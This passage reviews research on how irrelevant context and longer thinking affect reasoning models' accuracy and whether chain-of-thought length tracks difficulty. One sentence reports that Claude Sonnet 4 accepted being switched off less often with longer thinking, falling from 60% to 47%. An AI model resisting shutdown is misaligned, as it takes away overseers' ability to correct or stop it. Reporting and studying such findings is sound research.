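Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both setups. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's fell much further, from about 70% to 30%, but only in the natural setup. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, but it tended to write shorter chains on this task, so it had less opportunity to go wrong.

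With Python code as the distractor, Opus 4's accuracy fell with longer thinking, to about 80% in the controlled setup and by less in the natural one. R1's accuracy stayed roughly level. In the controlled setup, o3 became more accurate with longer thinking but remained less accurate than Opus 4, even after Opus 4's decline. A model that improves with longer thinking is therefore not necessarily the better choice for a prompt with distractors.

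### Puzzles that look familiar

Many of the chains contained much more complicated reasoning than the counting problems needed. Gema and colleagues suspected that the models had learnt to attempt a complicated solution whenever a problem mentions probabilities or resembles a known puzzle. To test this, they wrote 812 trivial questions that look like famous paradoxes. One gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, because the text mentions one room.

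In the controlled setup, Opus 4 and R1 again became less accurate with longer thinking. Their chains of thought typically began with the name of the paradox and then applied its usual solution to a question that didn't need it.

Some versions also contained one to seven distractors, which tended to raise accuracy in the controlled setup, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues think the added text made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model focused more on the actual question. R1's decline was also strongest with few distractors. Longer thinking can evidently reduce accuracy for reasons other than distraction, and irrelevant text can sometimes help by hiding a question's misleading resemblance to a paradox.

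### Predicting grades

The next task used real data about students. The model received facts such as a student's daily hours of study, sleep and physical activity, and had to predict a grade between 0 and 10. The researchers measured the error over 500 students as

RMSE = √[((p₁ − g₁)² + … + (pₙ − gₙ)²) / n],

where p is the predicted grade, g is the real one and n is the number of students. Squaring makes large errors count more.

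Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, far higher than any other variable in the data. When Opus 4 answered without thinking, its predictions followed study hours fairly closely. As it thought longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which plausibly affect grades but are poor predictors in this dataset.

One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and spent 9 on physical activity. The student's actual grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without thinking, 6.7 with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In its longest chain of thought, the model treated the nine hours of activity as the main obstacle to a good grade.

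Adding the records and grades of 8 or 16 other students to the prompt improved predictions at every thinking length, and longer thinking no longer increased the error, except in o3-mini. The chains of thought show that the model used the examples by finding the most similar student and predicting a grade close to that student's.

The examples therefore have to be representative. In an artificial version of the data, the error was 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples came from the same group as the student and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different group. Longer thinking made no difference to either figure.

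Without examples, the results varied between models. In the controlled setup, longer thinking clearly increased error for Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini but reduced it for Qwen3-32B. In the natural setup, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini showed a clear increase. Sleep and stress aren't strictly irrelevant either, since they could affect a grade. The task is therefore better evidence that long thinking can make models give weak clues too much weight than that it makes them use irrelevant text.

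### Logic puzzles

The last main task is a set of 200 "zebra puzzles", in which clues such as "the squash player is immediately to the left of the person who likes fishing" determine who has which hobby, sport or drink. Puzzles with grids of up to 7 × 7 contain some distracting clues, but the 8 × 8 puzzles contain none.

In the natural setup, all nine models were less accurate in their longer responses. They worked through the clues in order in their shortest chains, but in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and kept revisiting deductions they had already made.

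In the controlled setup, by contrast, larger thinking budgets generally raised the accuracy of the three Claude models and o3-mini, although Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse at intermediate lengths before recovering. Most of the other models showed no clear trend. In one place the paper describes DeepSeek-R1's accuracy as declining sharply, and in another as flat to noisy. So the same models could be more accurate when the prompt asked for more thinking, even if their naturally long responses were less accurate.

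### Where longer thinking did no harm

Gema and colleagues designed their main tasks to reveal failures, but they also report several tests in which longer thinking did little or no harm. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no inverse scaling on three sets of ordinary school arithmetic. The same was true even on GSM-IC, where the researchers selected the hardest distractors, which are on topic, involve similar people and contain numbers close to the answer.

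This is evidence against a general rule that thinking makes distraction worse. But the chains of thought on these problems were shorter than 1,000 tokens even at the largest budgets, so we can't infer from this test what would have happened at 10,000 tokens.

The type of distractor also mattered. The researchers added other kinds of text to the counting problems, including remarks about cognitive biases and the philosophical essence of an apple, and some of this text mentioned a wrong total. Accuracy still stayed nearly perfect at all lengths, falling by at most about 2 percentage points. The mathematics and code may have been more harmful because they look like something to use in a calculation.

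The same three models also did nine tasks from an earlier competition to find problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Longer thinking mostly helped or made no difference. On 15 sets of questions about AI safety, which contain no distractors, most trends were flat or unclear. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4. With longer thinking, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%.

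### Wrong because long, or long because lost?

The natural setup produced the most dramatic results, but those results are weak evidence that longer thinking causes mistakes. Suppose a model answers Mara's pencil problem five times, with the note about Lena's pencils in the prompt. The samples in this table are invented.

| Rank by length | Tokens | Content of the chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
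| 1 | 120 | Solves the problem directly | 39 |
| 2 | 150 | Solves the problem directly | 39 |
| 3 | 210 | Solves the problem and checks once | 39 |
| 4 | 700 | Discusses Mara and Lena at length | 46 |
| 5 | 1,100 | Discusses Mara and Lena at length | 46 |

The three shortest responses are right and the two longest are wrong. In the long responses, the model may have found 39 after 150 tokens, gone on to reason about why the prompt mentions Lena, and ended up answering for her. If so, the extra length caused the errors, and the model would have answered correctly if stopped at 150 tokens.

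Another possibility is that the model took the question to be about Lena from the first line, then noticed that the names didn't match and used hundreds of tokens trying to make sense of this. In that case the table would look the same, but the responses would be long because the model was confused, and stopping it earlier wouldn't have helped.

Ranking each question's responses by length keeps differences in difficulty between questions from skewing the comparison, because every question contributes one response to each rank. The ranking doesn't control for differences between attempts at the same question, such as whether the model got stuck on one of them. Someone raised this objection on the forum LessWrong, in connection with the post where Gema and colleagues presented their results.

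A short calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model gets lost early in 30% of its attempts, and that it then answers correctly 22% of the time, compared with 70% otherwise. Suppose also that lost attempts are always longer than the others, but that their length does no further harm. The longest of five responses is a lost one unless all five attempts went well, which has a probability of

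1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

The longest responses then have an accuracy of 0.83 × 22% + 0.17 × 70% = 30%. The shortest response is lost only if all five are, so its accuracy is almost exactly 70%. From shortest to longest, the accuracies are 70%, 69%, 62%, 47% and 30%.

These inputs show that a fall as large as DeepSeek-R1's, from 70% to 30%, is possible even if shortening would not have improved any response. They were chosen to match that fall, so they don't show that it happened this way.

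The differences between the two setups suggest something like this did happen. R1's accuracy on the counting task fell steeply with natural length but showed no clear trend with requested length. On the zebra puzzles, four models improved with larger budgets, even though their longer natural responses were less accurate. A solver that makes a wrong deduction in such a puzzle will eventually reach a contradiction and have to backtrack, which takes more tokens. Gema and colleagues instead suggest that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose the length themselves, and that a budget may discourage aimless exploration. Both explanations could be partly right.

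*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) provides similar evidence from problems without distractors, interpreting R1's unusually long chains as a sign that the model is struggling.

### Length and hard negatives on NoisyBench

Lee and colleagues repeated the natural setup on NoisyBench, using clean prompts and prompts that contained a hard negative. With clean prompts, longer responses were less accurate on the social-bias questions and logic puzzles, but more accurate on requests from shop customers and on Musique, which requires combining facts from several documents. With hard negatives, longer responses were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model in the comparison.

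This extends the finding beyond toy problems about fruit and reverses the pattern on datasets where longer responses had been better. Lee and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning hurts performance when there are distractors. But their method has the same weakness as any ranking by length, because a hard negative could make the model get lost more often, and those attempts would then make up much of the longest group. The reversal shows that the distractor changed the relationship between length and accuracy, but not that shorter thinking would have produced more correct answers.

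### Asking for more thinking

The controlled setup largely avoids this problem because the researchers chose the thinking budgets in advance. The Claude models' decline on the counting task is therefore much better evidence than R1's larger decline that longer thinking lowers accuracy.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) shows that the measured effect of longer reasoning can depend heavily on the method. The experiment, which used no distractors, randomly assigned instructions to reason at greater length on questions with deliberately uncertain answers and on matched questions with definite answers. The instruction lowered accuracy on the uncertain questions by an estimated 17.3 percentage points and did not lower it on the others. When the analysis instead used the number of reasoning steps the models actually wrote, the sign of the effect reversed. The effect of the instruction was clear in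 three Qwen models, inconclusive in several others and in the opposite direction in phi3.5.

Comparing responses by their observed length can also make thinking look more useful than it is. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of bias in models' estimates, longer reasoning by Claude Opus 4.7 was associated with lower bias on eight of nine questions. The study suggests that the model's first estimate could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias.

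Assigning a budget may also affect the answer in ways other than by changing the length of the thinking. In the pencil problem, a model told to use 16,384 tokens could infer that 39 is too easy an answer and look for a hidden complication. The instruction, rather than the extra thinking, may then have caused the mistake. Claude Opus 4 was sensitive to this kind of hint when it answered 26 games, explaining that the word "calculate" suggested using the given numbers mathematically instead of just counting.

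A third setup partly addresses this concern. Gema and colleagues again named a budget, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, but told the model it didn't need to use it all. The Claude models still became less accurate with longer thinking when the distractors were mathematical. When the distractors were Python code, Opus 4's accuracy declined less than before, and Sonnet 3.7's stayed level.

The order to use every token therefore can't fully explain the Claude results. The milder prompt still mentions a large budget, which could also suggest a difficult problem. The natural setup has no such hint, and the Claude models also did worse with longer thinking there, but that setup has the selection problem. Because the Claude models declined in both setups, and each setup has a different weakness, it is more likely that longer thinking harmed them on this task. The evidence is much weaker for R1 and the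 two Qwen models, which declined only in the natural setup.

Another way to test this is to switch thinking on or off while keeping the prompt the same. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) did this using reference texts that contained stray instructions the model should ignore. Thinking made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters consistently worse at ignoring them. It helped only in larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, which use just some of their parameters for each token. This comparison shows the effect of turning thinking on, which could differ from the effect of doubling the length of a chain of thought.

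### Making a model check again

The most direct test is to lengthen a finished chain of thought. *Reasoning Shift* did this with two 2026 models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. Both had solved the 400 olympiad-level problems of IMOAnswerBench with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, which had shortened their chains. At the end of each chain, the researchers inserted the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" and let the model continue. They kept the plays in the prompt in one version and removed them in the other.

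| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| With the plays, original chain | 67.0% (6,252 tokens) | 67.8% (16,415 tokens) |
| Same chain plus a check, plays still in the prompt | 68.3% (8,058 tokens) | 68.5% (18,191 tokens) |
| Same chain plus a check, plays removed | 71.8% (10,301 tokens) | 69.3% (19,865 tokens) |
| Clean prompt from the start | 72.7% (9,240 tokens) | 74.5% (28,771 tokens) |

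Selection can't explain these differences, because the researchers extended the same chains whether or not the model had got lost. Longer thinking didn't make the distraction worse here, and it helped slightly. With the plays still in the prompt, though, it added only about five correct answers for Gemma and three for Qwen, too few to be sure the gains are real.

Removing the plays before the check had a larger effect on Gemma, giving about 19 more correct answers than the original chains and bringing its accuracy close to that with a clean prompt. Its checks were also longer without the plays, so the irrelevant text seems to have made it check less even when explicitly asked to check. Qwen recovered only a small part of its loss. In this comparison, no model rechecked chains written with a clean prompt, so some of the improvement may come just from taking a second look at a hard problem.

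This result seems to conflict with the decline of the Claude models on the counting task, but the two tests differ in how often the first answer is right. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that further thinking fixes, and b the share of correct answers that it spoils. Accuracy after further thinking is

a + (1 − a)f − ab.

Further thinking therefore helps only if (1 − a)f exceeds ab. Suppose it fixes half of the wrong answers. If 67% of first answers are correct, as with Gemma, it can spoil up to 25% of those correct answers before accuracy falls. If 99% are correct, as on a trivial counting problem, it can spoil only about 0.5%.

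The kind of irrelevant text also affects b. Shakespeare's plays don't suggest another answer to an olympiad problem, but the percentages in the counting problems look like clues, so each time the model returns to them, it may replace a correct 2 with something like 26. On this account, extra thinking is most likely to do harm when the question is easy and the distractor looks useful, and a higher effort level is more likely to help when the question is hard and the irrelevant text is easy to recognise. The results of both studies fit this account, but neither study varied question difficulty and distractor type separately.

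## Can models be trained or prompted to ignore irrelevant context?

Many explanations of why irrelevant context harms models suggest a remedy, so trying the remedy also tests the explanation. If models get distracted because their training prompts had too little irrelevant text, training on prompts with distractors should help. If outcome rewards don't teach a model to filter text, an extra reward for relying on the right source should help. And if irrelevant text does harm just by being in the prompt, telling the model to ignore it may achieve little, and the text has to be removed.

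### Asking the model to be careful

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore irrelevant information. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) tried this in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* with Llama-2-70B-chat on GSM-IC, the arithmetic test that adds one irrelevant sentence to each problem. They found no consistent improvement.

Lee and colleagues tested a more elaborate prompt on NoisyBench, using a format designed to help models find and use the relevant parts of a large document collection. It did little to improve reasoning models' scores. Qwen3-4B's average score changed from 35.7 to 34.8 with unrelated documents, from 34.8 to 32.6 with old chats and from 24.6 to 25.0 with hard negatives. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, every change was smaller than one point.

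*Reasoning Shift* tried to keep chains from shortening by asking for more thinking. It tested several prompts and reported the best one, which DeepSeek uses for the maximum effort level of its V4 model. The table shows reasoning tokens on IMOAnswerBench, with accuracy in brackets. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Prompt | Clean | With Shakespeare's plays | Shortening |
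|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Standard | 24,180 (73.8%) | 11,876 (64.0%) | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Maximum effort | 27,525 (73.9%) | 13,494 (61.8%) | 51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Standard | 9,240 (72.7%) | 6,252 (67.0%) | 32% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Maximum effort | 10,624 (73.8%) | 7,198 (70.9%) | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Standard | 28,771 (74.5%) | 16,415 (67.8%) | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Maximum effort | 28,755 (74.4%) | 15,960 (70.5%) | 44% |

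The prompt made gpt-oss-120b and Gemma write about 14% to 15% more both with and without the plays, so the plays still shortened the chains by the same proportion. When the plays were included, accuracy with the prompt was 3.9 points higher for Gemma and 2.7 higher for Qwen, but 2.2 lower for gpt-oss-120b. On 400 problems, chance alone could produce changes of this size. Longer thinking can't explain Qwen's gain, because its chains became slightly shorter.

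### Removing the text first

Weston and Sukhbaatar's own method, System 2 Attention, calls the model twice. The model first rewrites the prompt, keeping only the question and the text useful for answering it. It then answers from the rewritten prompt without seeing the original. For the pencil problem, the first call should delete the note about Lena and return the sentences about Mara.

This raised Llama-2-70B-chat's accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on GSM-IC problems with an on-topic distractor. The researchers also tested trivia questions to which the user had added an opinion, such as a tentative wrong answer. Here they compared several versions of the prompt:

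| What the model saw when it answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The original prompt, with the opinion | 62.8% |
| The original prompt plus a request for an unbiased answer | 71.7% |
| The original and the rewritten prompt | 74.5% |
| Only the rewritten prompt | 80.3% |
| A prompt that never contained the opinion | 82.0% |

The model was less accurate when it saw the original text alongside the cleaned version than when it saw the cleaned version alone. This is expected under the softmax account of attention, since text that stays in the prompt keeps some weight. But Llama-2 is an old model without reasoning training, so the gains from cleaning may be quite different for a current reasoning model.

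The method needs an extra call, and the first call has to copy out everything relevant, which takes a lot of compute if the relevant text is long. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off long passages while copying. If the first call deletes something the answer depends on, the second can't recover it. The rewriting also removed a useful hint when the user's suggested answer was correct.

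How good does such a filter have to be? *The First Drop of Ink* derives how a model's attention to one useful document depends on the other documents. In a simplified form, with documents of equal length, the useful one receives a share of

1 / (1 + w · exp(−Δ_w) + h · exp(−Δ_h)),

where w is the number of weak distractors and h the number of hard ones. Δ_w and Δ_h are the amounts by which their attention scores fall below that of the useful document. Suppose the useful document scores 9, hard distractors score 8 and weak ones score 1, as in the paper's illustration. With 90 weak distractors, the shares are:

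| Hard distractors left in the prompt | Share of attention for the useful document |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 0 | 97% |

In this example, a filter that catches half of the hard distractors achieves little. Measured accuracy followed a similar curve. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, 58% of the total loss came from replacing the first 10% of the filler with hard distractors. If every hard distractor did equal harm, the figure would be 10%. The experiments tested how well models such as Llama-3.1-8B find facts in long prompts, so they don't show how much of the loss a reasoning model could recover by checking.

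An imperfect filter can still help by shortening the prompt, which accounted for most of the gain from filtering in this study. The researchers still recommend better search, so that hard distractors never enter the prompt.

Lee and colleagues tested a different approach, context engineering, in which one language model improves the instructions or notes given to another. They tried GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt; Dynamic Cheatsheet, which accumulates notes from earlier questions; and ACE, which maintains a structured playbook of advice. None of the three improved the scores much. Lee and colleagues observe that these methods often removed only some of the noise, sometimes discarded necessary information, and relied on language models that could themselves be distracted.

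This is weaker evidence against filtering than it might seem, because the methods reuse advice across questions rather than filter each prompt. The playbook could itself add as many as 80,000 tokens. The methods also used Gemini 3 to write the advice, which adds to their cost.

An agent could also avoid the problem by giving each subtask to a fresh model call that contains nothing else. *Reasoning Shift* mentions such methods without testing them. In its closest test, removing the plays before a second check brought Gemma's accuracy almost back to its level with a clean prompt. In practice, the hard part is deciding what to include in each call, which is another filtering problem.

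### Training on problems with distractors

Yang and colleagues tested whether training a model on data without distractors makes it easy to distract. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 generated arithmetic problems of up to 15 steps, varying the number of distractors between runs. The table shows step accuracy after each run.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, clean | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16 to 22 steps, with distractors |
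|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 13.2% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% | 6.9% |
| Moderate number | 69.4% | 65.8% | 7.2% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% | 18.6% |
| Mixture of these levels | 78.1% | 73.2% | 15.3% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled the model's accuracy on problems of familiar length that contained distractors, without lowering its accuracy on clean ones. Clean training data was clearly a large part of why this model had done poorly on problems with distractors. Longer problems remained difficult, but most of that difficulty came from something other than distraction, since the same model solved only 19.9% of long problems that had no distractors.

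Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety, because training on the mixture did worse than training on many distractors alone. The results for few and moderate numbers of distractors make this conclusion less certain. Training with a few distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems by about 15 points, although those training problems were nearly clean. This drop is unexplained, so the 5-point difference between the last two rows is hard to interpret. Problems with many distractors are also longer, so the model may have benefited from seeing more text.

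The training and test problems came from the same generator and used the same sentence templates, so a model could have learnt to trace the dependencies in these templates without getting better at ignoring a lighthouse page or an old chat. The method also requires retraining the model. Updating all its parameters worked better than LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters.

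Yang and colleagues then added a tree search that runs while the model is answering. At each step, the model proposes several continuations, and a second model scores the solution so far with each one added. The search continues from the best-scoring ones and discards the rest. After "4 × 12 = 48", for example, the candidates might include "48 − 9 = 39" and "6 × 10 = 60", and the latter should get a low score because it concerns Lena. The researchers trained the scoring model on solutions into which they had inserted irrelevant quantities and arithmetic mistakes.

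For the model trained with many distractors, the search raised step accuracy from 78.0% to 79.5% on problems of familiar length and from 18.6% to 24.2% on longer ones. The largest gain in any condition was 6.3 points. For the model trained only on clean problems, the search raised accuracy on problems of familiar length by just 0.5 points, to 36.4%. A search can only choose among the steps the model proposes, so it may help little if nearly all of them are wrong. It also takes a lot of computation, because the model generates many steps that don't appear in the final solution and the second model has to score them all.

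### Restoring the length of the chain

*Reasoning Shift* tested whether the model skips checks because its training prompts contained no irrelevant text. The researchers took the version of Olmo 3 that had learnt to reason only by imitating example chains of thought, and trained it further on 10% of those examples. They left some prompts unchanged and added up to 16,000 tokens before the others, using Shakespeare, one irrelevant chat turn or several such turns. They then tested the model on MATH-500 with up to 32,000 tokens of added text.

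| Text before the problem | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% (2,671 tokens) | 96.1% (2,869 tokens) |
| 16,000 tokens of chat | 92.2% (1,781 tokens) | 94.5% (2,674 tokens) |
| 32,000 tokens of chat | 89.1% (1,611 tokens) | 89.8% (2,606 tokens) |
| 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 91.4% (1,908 tokens) | 93.8% (2,806 tokens) |

The training almost eliminated the shortening, as that explanation predicts. With Shakespeare in the prompt, the original model's chains of thought were 29% shorter than with a clean prompt, while the retrained model's were only 2% shorter.

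Accuracy recovered much less. The loss caused by Shakespeare shrank only from 3.1 points to 2.3, and the loss from 32,000 tokens of chat grew from 5.4 to 6.3. These changes are small enough to be chance, but if shorter chains caused most of the errors, restoring the length should have removed most of the loss. The retrained model may have imitated checking without catching many more mistakes. The irrelevant text may also reduce accuracy in ways unrelated to chain length.

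The additional training took little compute compared with the original training, but the test was fairly easy because both the training and test prompts contained Shakespeare and irrelevant chat turns. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model would keep its chain length with an unfamiliar kind of text. Accuracy also rose with clean prompts, so part of the improvement may just come from more training.

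### Rewarding the right source

A correct answer earns the same outcome reward even if the model got it by luck or after relying on a distractor. Lee and colleagues therefore added a Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), which the model earns for finding the useful part of the prompt. To train with it, they built a dataset, NoisyInstruct, from questions in mathematics, programming, science and other subjects. Each question comes alone, with a hint, with a distractor or with both. A language model wrote the hints, which contain useful background but not the answer.

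The reward works as follows:

1. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the information it considers useful into a marked reference span.
2. A judge, which is another language model, compares this span with the gold reference, a text already known to be useful, such as the hint.
3. The judge gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
4. The training algorithm combines this with the outcome reward for the final answer.

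Suppose the pencil problem comes with the note about Lena and a hint that the total in several equal boxes is the number of boxes times the contents of one. The model makes three attempts. If both rewards count equally, GRPO's formula gives these advantages:

| Cited text | Answer | Advantage with outcome reward only | Advantage with both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hint | 39 | +0.71 | +1.22 |
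| The note about Lena | 39 | +0.71 | 0 |
| The note about Lena | 46 | −1.41 | −1.22 |

With the outcome reward alone, training encourages the second attempt as much as the first. With RARE, it encourages only the first.

Lee and colleagues compared this with outcome reward alone and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given responses. All three methods used NoisyInstruct. The scores below are harmonic means over the eleven NoisyBench datasets.

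| Model | Distractor | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward + RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Unrelated documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Old chats | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Unrelated documents | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Old chats | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
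| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Unrelated documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Old chats | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negatives | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The first row uses 44.7 instead of the published figure. Lee and colleagues report 55.5, a gain of 55%, but the harmonic mean of their eleven scores is about 44.7, a gain of 25%. Most of RARE's advantage over outcome reward in this row comes from the logic puzzles, where the score rose from 15.9 to 33.4. Without that rise, the average would be 39.4.

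The 4-billion-parameter model's starting point is also unclear. Lee and colleagues say they trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, but in their main results that model averages 45.2 with unrelated documents before training, not 35.7. If they trained an older Qwen3-4B instead, RARE only brought it to about the level of the newer release.

The largest relative gain is 306%, for the Llama model with hard negatives. As with the 80% fall, most of it comes from one near-zero score, which rose from 0.8 to 7.2. The model's ordinary average rose from 26.8 to 39.7 with outcome reward alone and to 42.4 with RARE.

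Supervised fine-tuning clearly harmed both Qwen models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. The effect on Llama is less clear. With unrelated documents, the model's harmonic mean fell from 11.6 to 8.9, but its ordinary average rose from 36.2 to 41.3. The Olmo experiment also used supervised fine-tuning but did no such damage, perhaps because it reused examples from the model's own earlier training.

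RARE did better than outcome reward alone in all nine rows, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. Lee and colleagues also found that the share of distracted chains fell during training. So the extra reward seems to help, but outcome reward on noisy data alone produced much of the gain in several rows, most clearly for the Llama model with hard negatives. No model in this comparison received the same reinforcement learning without distractors, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the noisy data. RARE also improved scores on clean prompts, which suggests some of the gain was general.

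The method takes a lot of resources. Every training question with a citation reward needs a gold reference, and a judge must assess each attempt. For the two smaller models, the judge took up four of the eight GPUs. The benefit carries over to longer prompts to some extent, since training prompts were at most 4,096 tokens long and most NoisyBench distractors exceed 12,000.

The results give little sign that RARE works by teaching models to find the right source. If it did, it should help most where there is a source to find. Averaged over all models and distractors in the table, RARE added 1.9 points to outcome reward on the three retrieval datasets and 1.5 on competition mathematics, where the prompt contains no useful passage to cite. The comparison is rough because the mathematics set is small.

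## Do harder problems get longer chains of thought?

Irrelevant text can change the length of a chain of thought without changing the problem, so length can be a misleading sign of difficulty when a prompt contains distractors. It could still be a good sign when the prompt is clean. Mara's pencil problem takes two operations and an olympiad problem may take hundreds, so a model will usually write more about the olympiad problem. Smaller differences in difficulty are harder to detect from length, and the results depend on how researchers define difficulty and which problems they compare.

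### Token counts and human response times

The best-known evidence that harder problems get longer chains of thought comes from a comparison with people. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared the number of reasoning tokens a model wrote for each problem with the time people took to solve it. They counted tokens instead of timing the model because a model's speed depends heavily on its hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

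They used seven tasks, with arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words counted as two. The sizes below come from two later studies of the same tasks: Hu and Wang (2026), *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, and Wang (2026), *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. The two Wangs are different people.

| Task | Problems | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits or in words | 168 | 60 people |
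| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 people |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 people |
| Relations, such as who is taller than whom | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuitive judgements about causes | 144 | 58 people |
| ARC, puzzles with coloured grids | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

An ARC puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

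For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between token counts and response times averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across the seven task averages. In posts about the paper, de Varda (2025) also reported a correlation of 0.92 for individual problems pooled across all tasks. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) found further evidence of this match in three models. Abductive reasoning means finding a plausible explanation for some facts. Arthur chose it because the form of such a problem doesn't reveal how hard it is, so a model can't use it to decide how much to write. The match was closer when the decoding method let the models explore several lines of reasoning.

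Chain length does not always match how hard a problem is for people. Marjanović and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 sentences that people find hard to process, such as garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation. (In "The old man the boat," for example, "man" is the verb.) The model wrote longer chains about these sentences, as expected, but it also tended to reason in long loops about simple control sentences that people process easily.

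In ARC, response time also includes more than reasoning, because people have to fill in the answer grid themselves. Among the failed attempts that Wang analysed, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. A large grid takes a person longer to fill in and a model more tokens to describe, even when the rule is simple. Some of the match between response time and chain-of-thought length on this task may come from the size of the grids.

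### One family of problems or several

A correlation of 0.92 suggests that length is an excellent guide to the difficulty of a single problem, but most of that figure comes from differences between tasks. Suppose a share B of the variation lies between tasks, and that this share is the same for tokens and response times. The correlation over all problems is then roughly

r = B · r_between + (1 − B) · r_within.

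With correlations of 0.97 between tasks and 0.57 within them, r is 0.92 if B is about 0.88. If length were unrelated to difficulty within a task, r would still be 0.88 × 0.97 = 0.85. This calculation is rough because 0.57 is a simple average over tasks of very different sizes. But it shows that a high correlation over mixed problems is weak evidence that length can separate a hard arithmetic problem from an easy one.

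Chain length is more useful if it can rank problems of the same kind, since anyone can already tell an ARC puzzle from a sum by reading it. The evidence for ranking within a kind is weaker than the evidence for differences between kinds. On ARC puzzles alone, Wang found rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 between human response times and the chain lengths of five reasoning models. All five correlations were statistically significant, so the link was weak but probably real. For DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a separate chain of thought before it answers, the correlation was −0.05.

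Other tasks gave higher figures. Hu and Wang repeated the comparison with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on every task except ARC. They measured

r = Corr(log C, log RT),

where C is the number of reasoning tokens and RT is the human response time. Taking logarithms makes a doubling count the same for short and long chains. Depending on the task, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. A user who learnt that chain length tracks difficulty well in one kind of problem couldn't assume that it would in another.

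The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, but the clean-prompt results in *Reasoning Shift* allow a rough check on two models from 2026. On average, Gemma 4 31B wrote about five times as many tokens on IMOAnswerBench as on the easier MATH-500, and Qwen3.5-27B wrote about six times as many. This again compares two benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether the hardest problems within either one got the longest chains.

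Lengths are hard to compare between models because their tokenizers differ. Open models also use more tokens than closed ones on similar tasks, according to Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*.

### Is the length just a learned habit?

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that a correlation with response times doesn't show that a model needs more tokens for harder problems. They varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b on six of the seven tasks, and in one condition they removed the chain of thought. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six.

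Vankov and colleagues also looked at 12 sums with one-digit or two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both. They suggest that models have learnt from training data in which harder problems come with longer worked solutions. The models would then be reproducing a pattern in the data instead of doing extra computation when a problem requires it.

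The accuracy test is good evidence that the model didn't need most of these tokens. But length could still indicate difficulty. A student who can do an exercise in her head may write out every step anyway, and she will write more for a longer exercise. Accuracy also can't rise much on problems that a model already solves, so Wang left arithmetic out of the analysis.

Hu and Wang tested the arithmetic result on a larger set of problems. They made four comparisons:

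- addition with subtraction
- sums without a carry with sums that need one
- two numbers with three
- one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers

The harder kind of problem got more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, which covered two models, two formats and three effort levels. This contradicts the conclusion Vankov and colleagues drew from 12 sums, at least about the direction of the effect.

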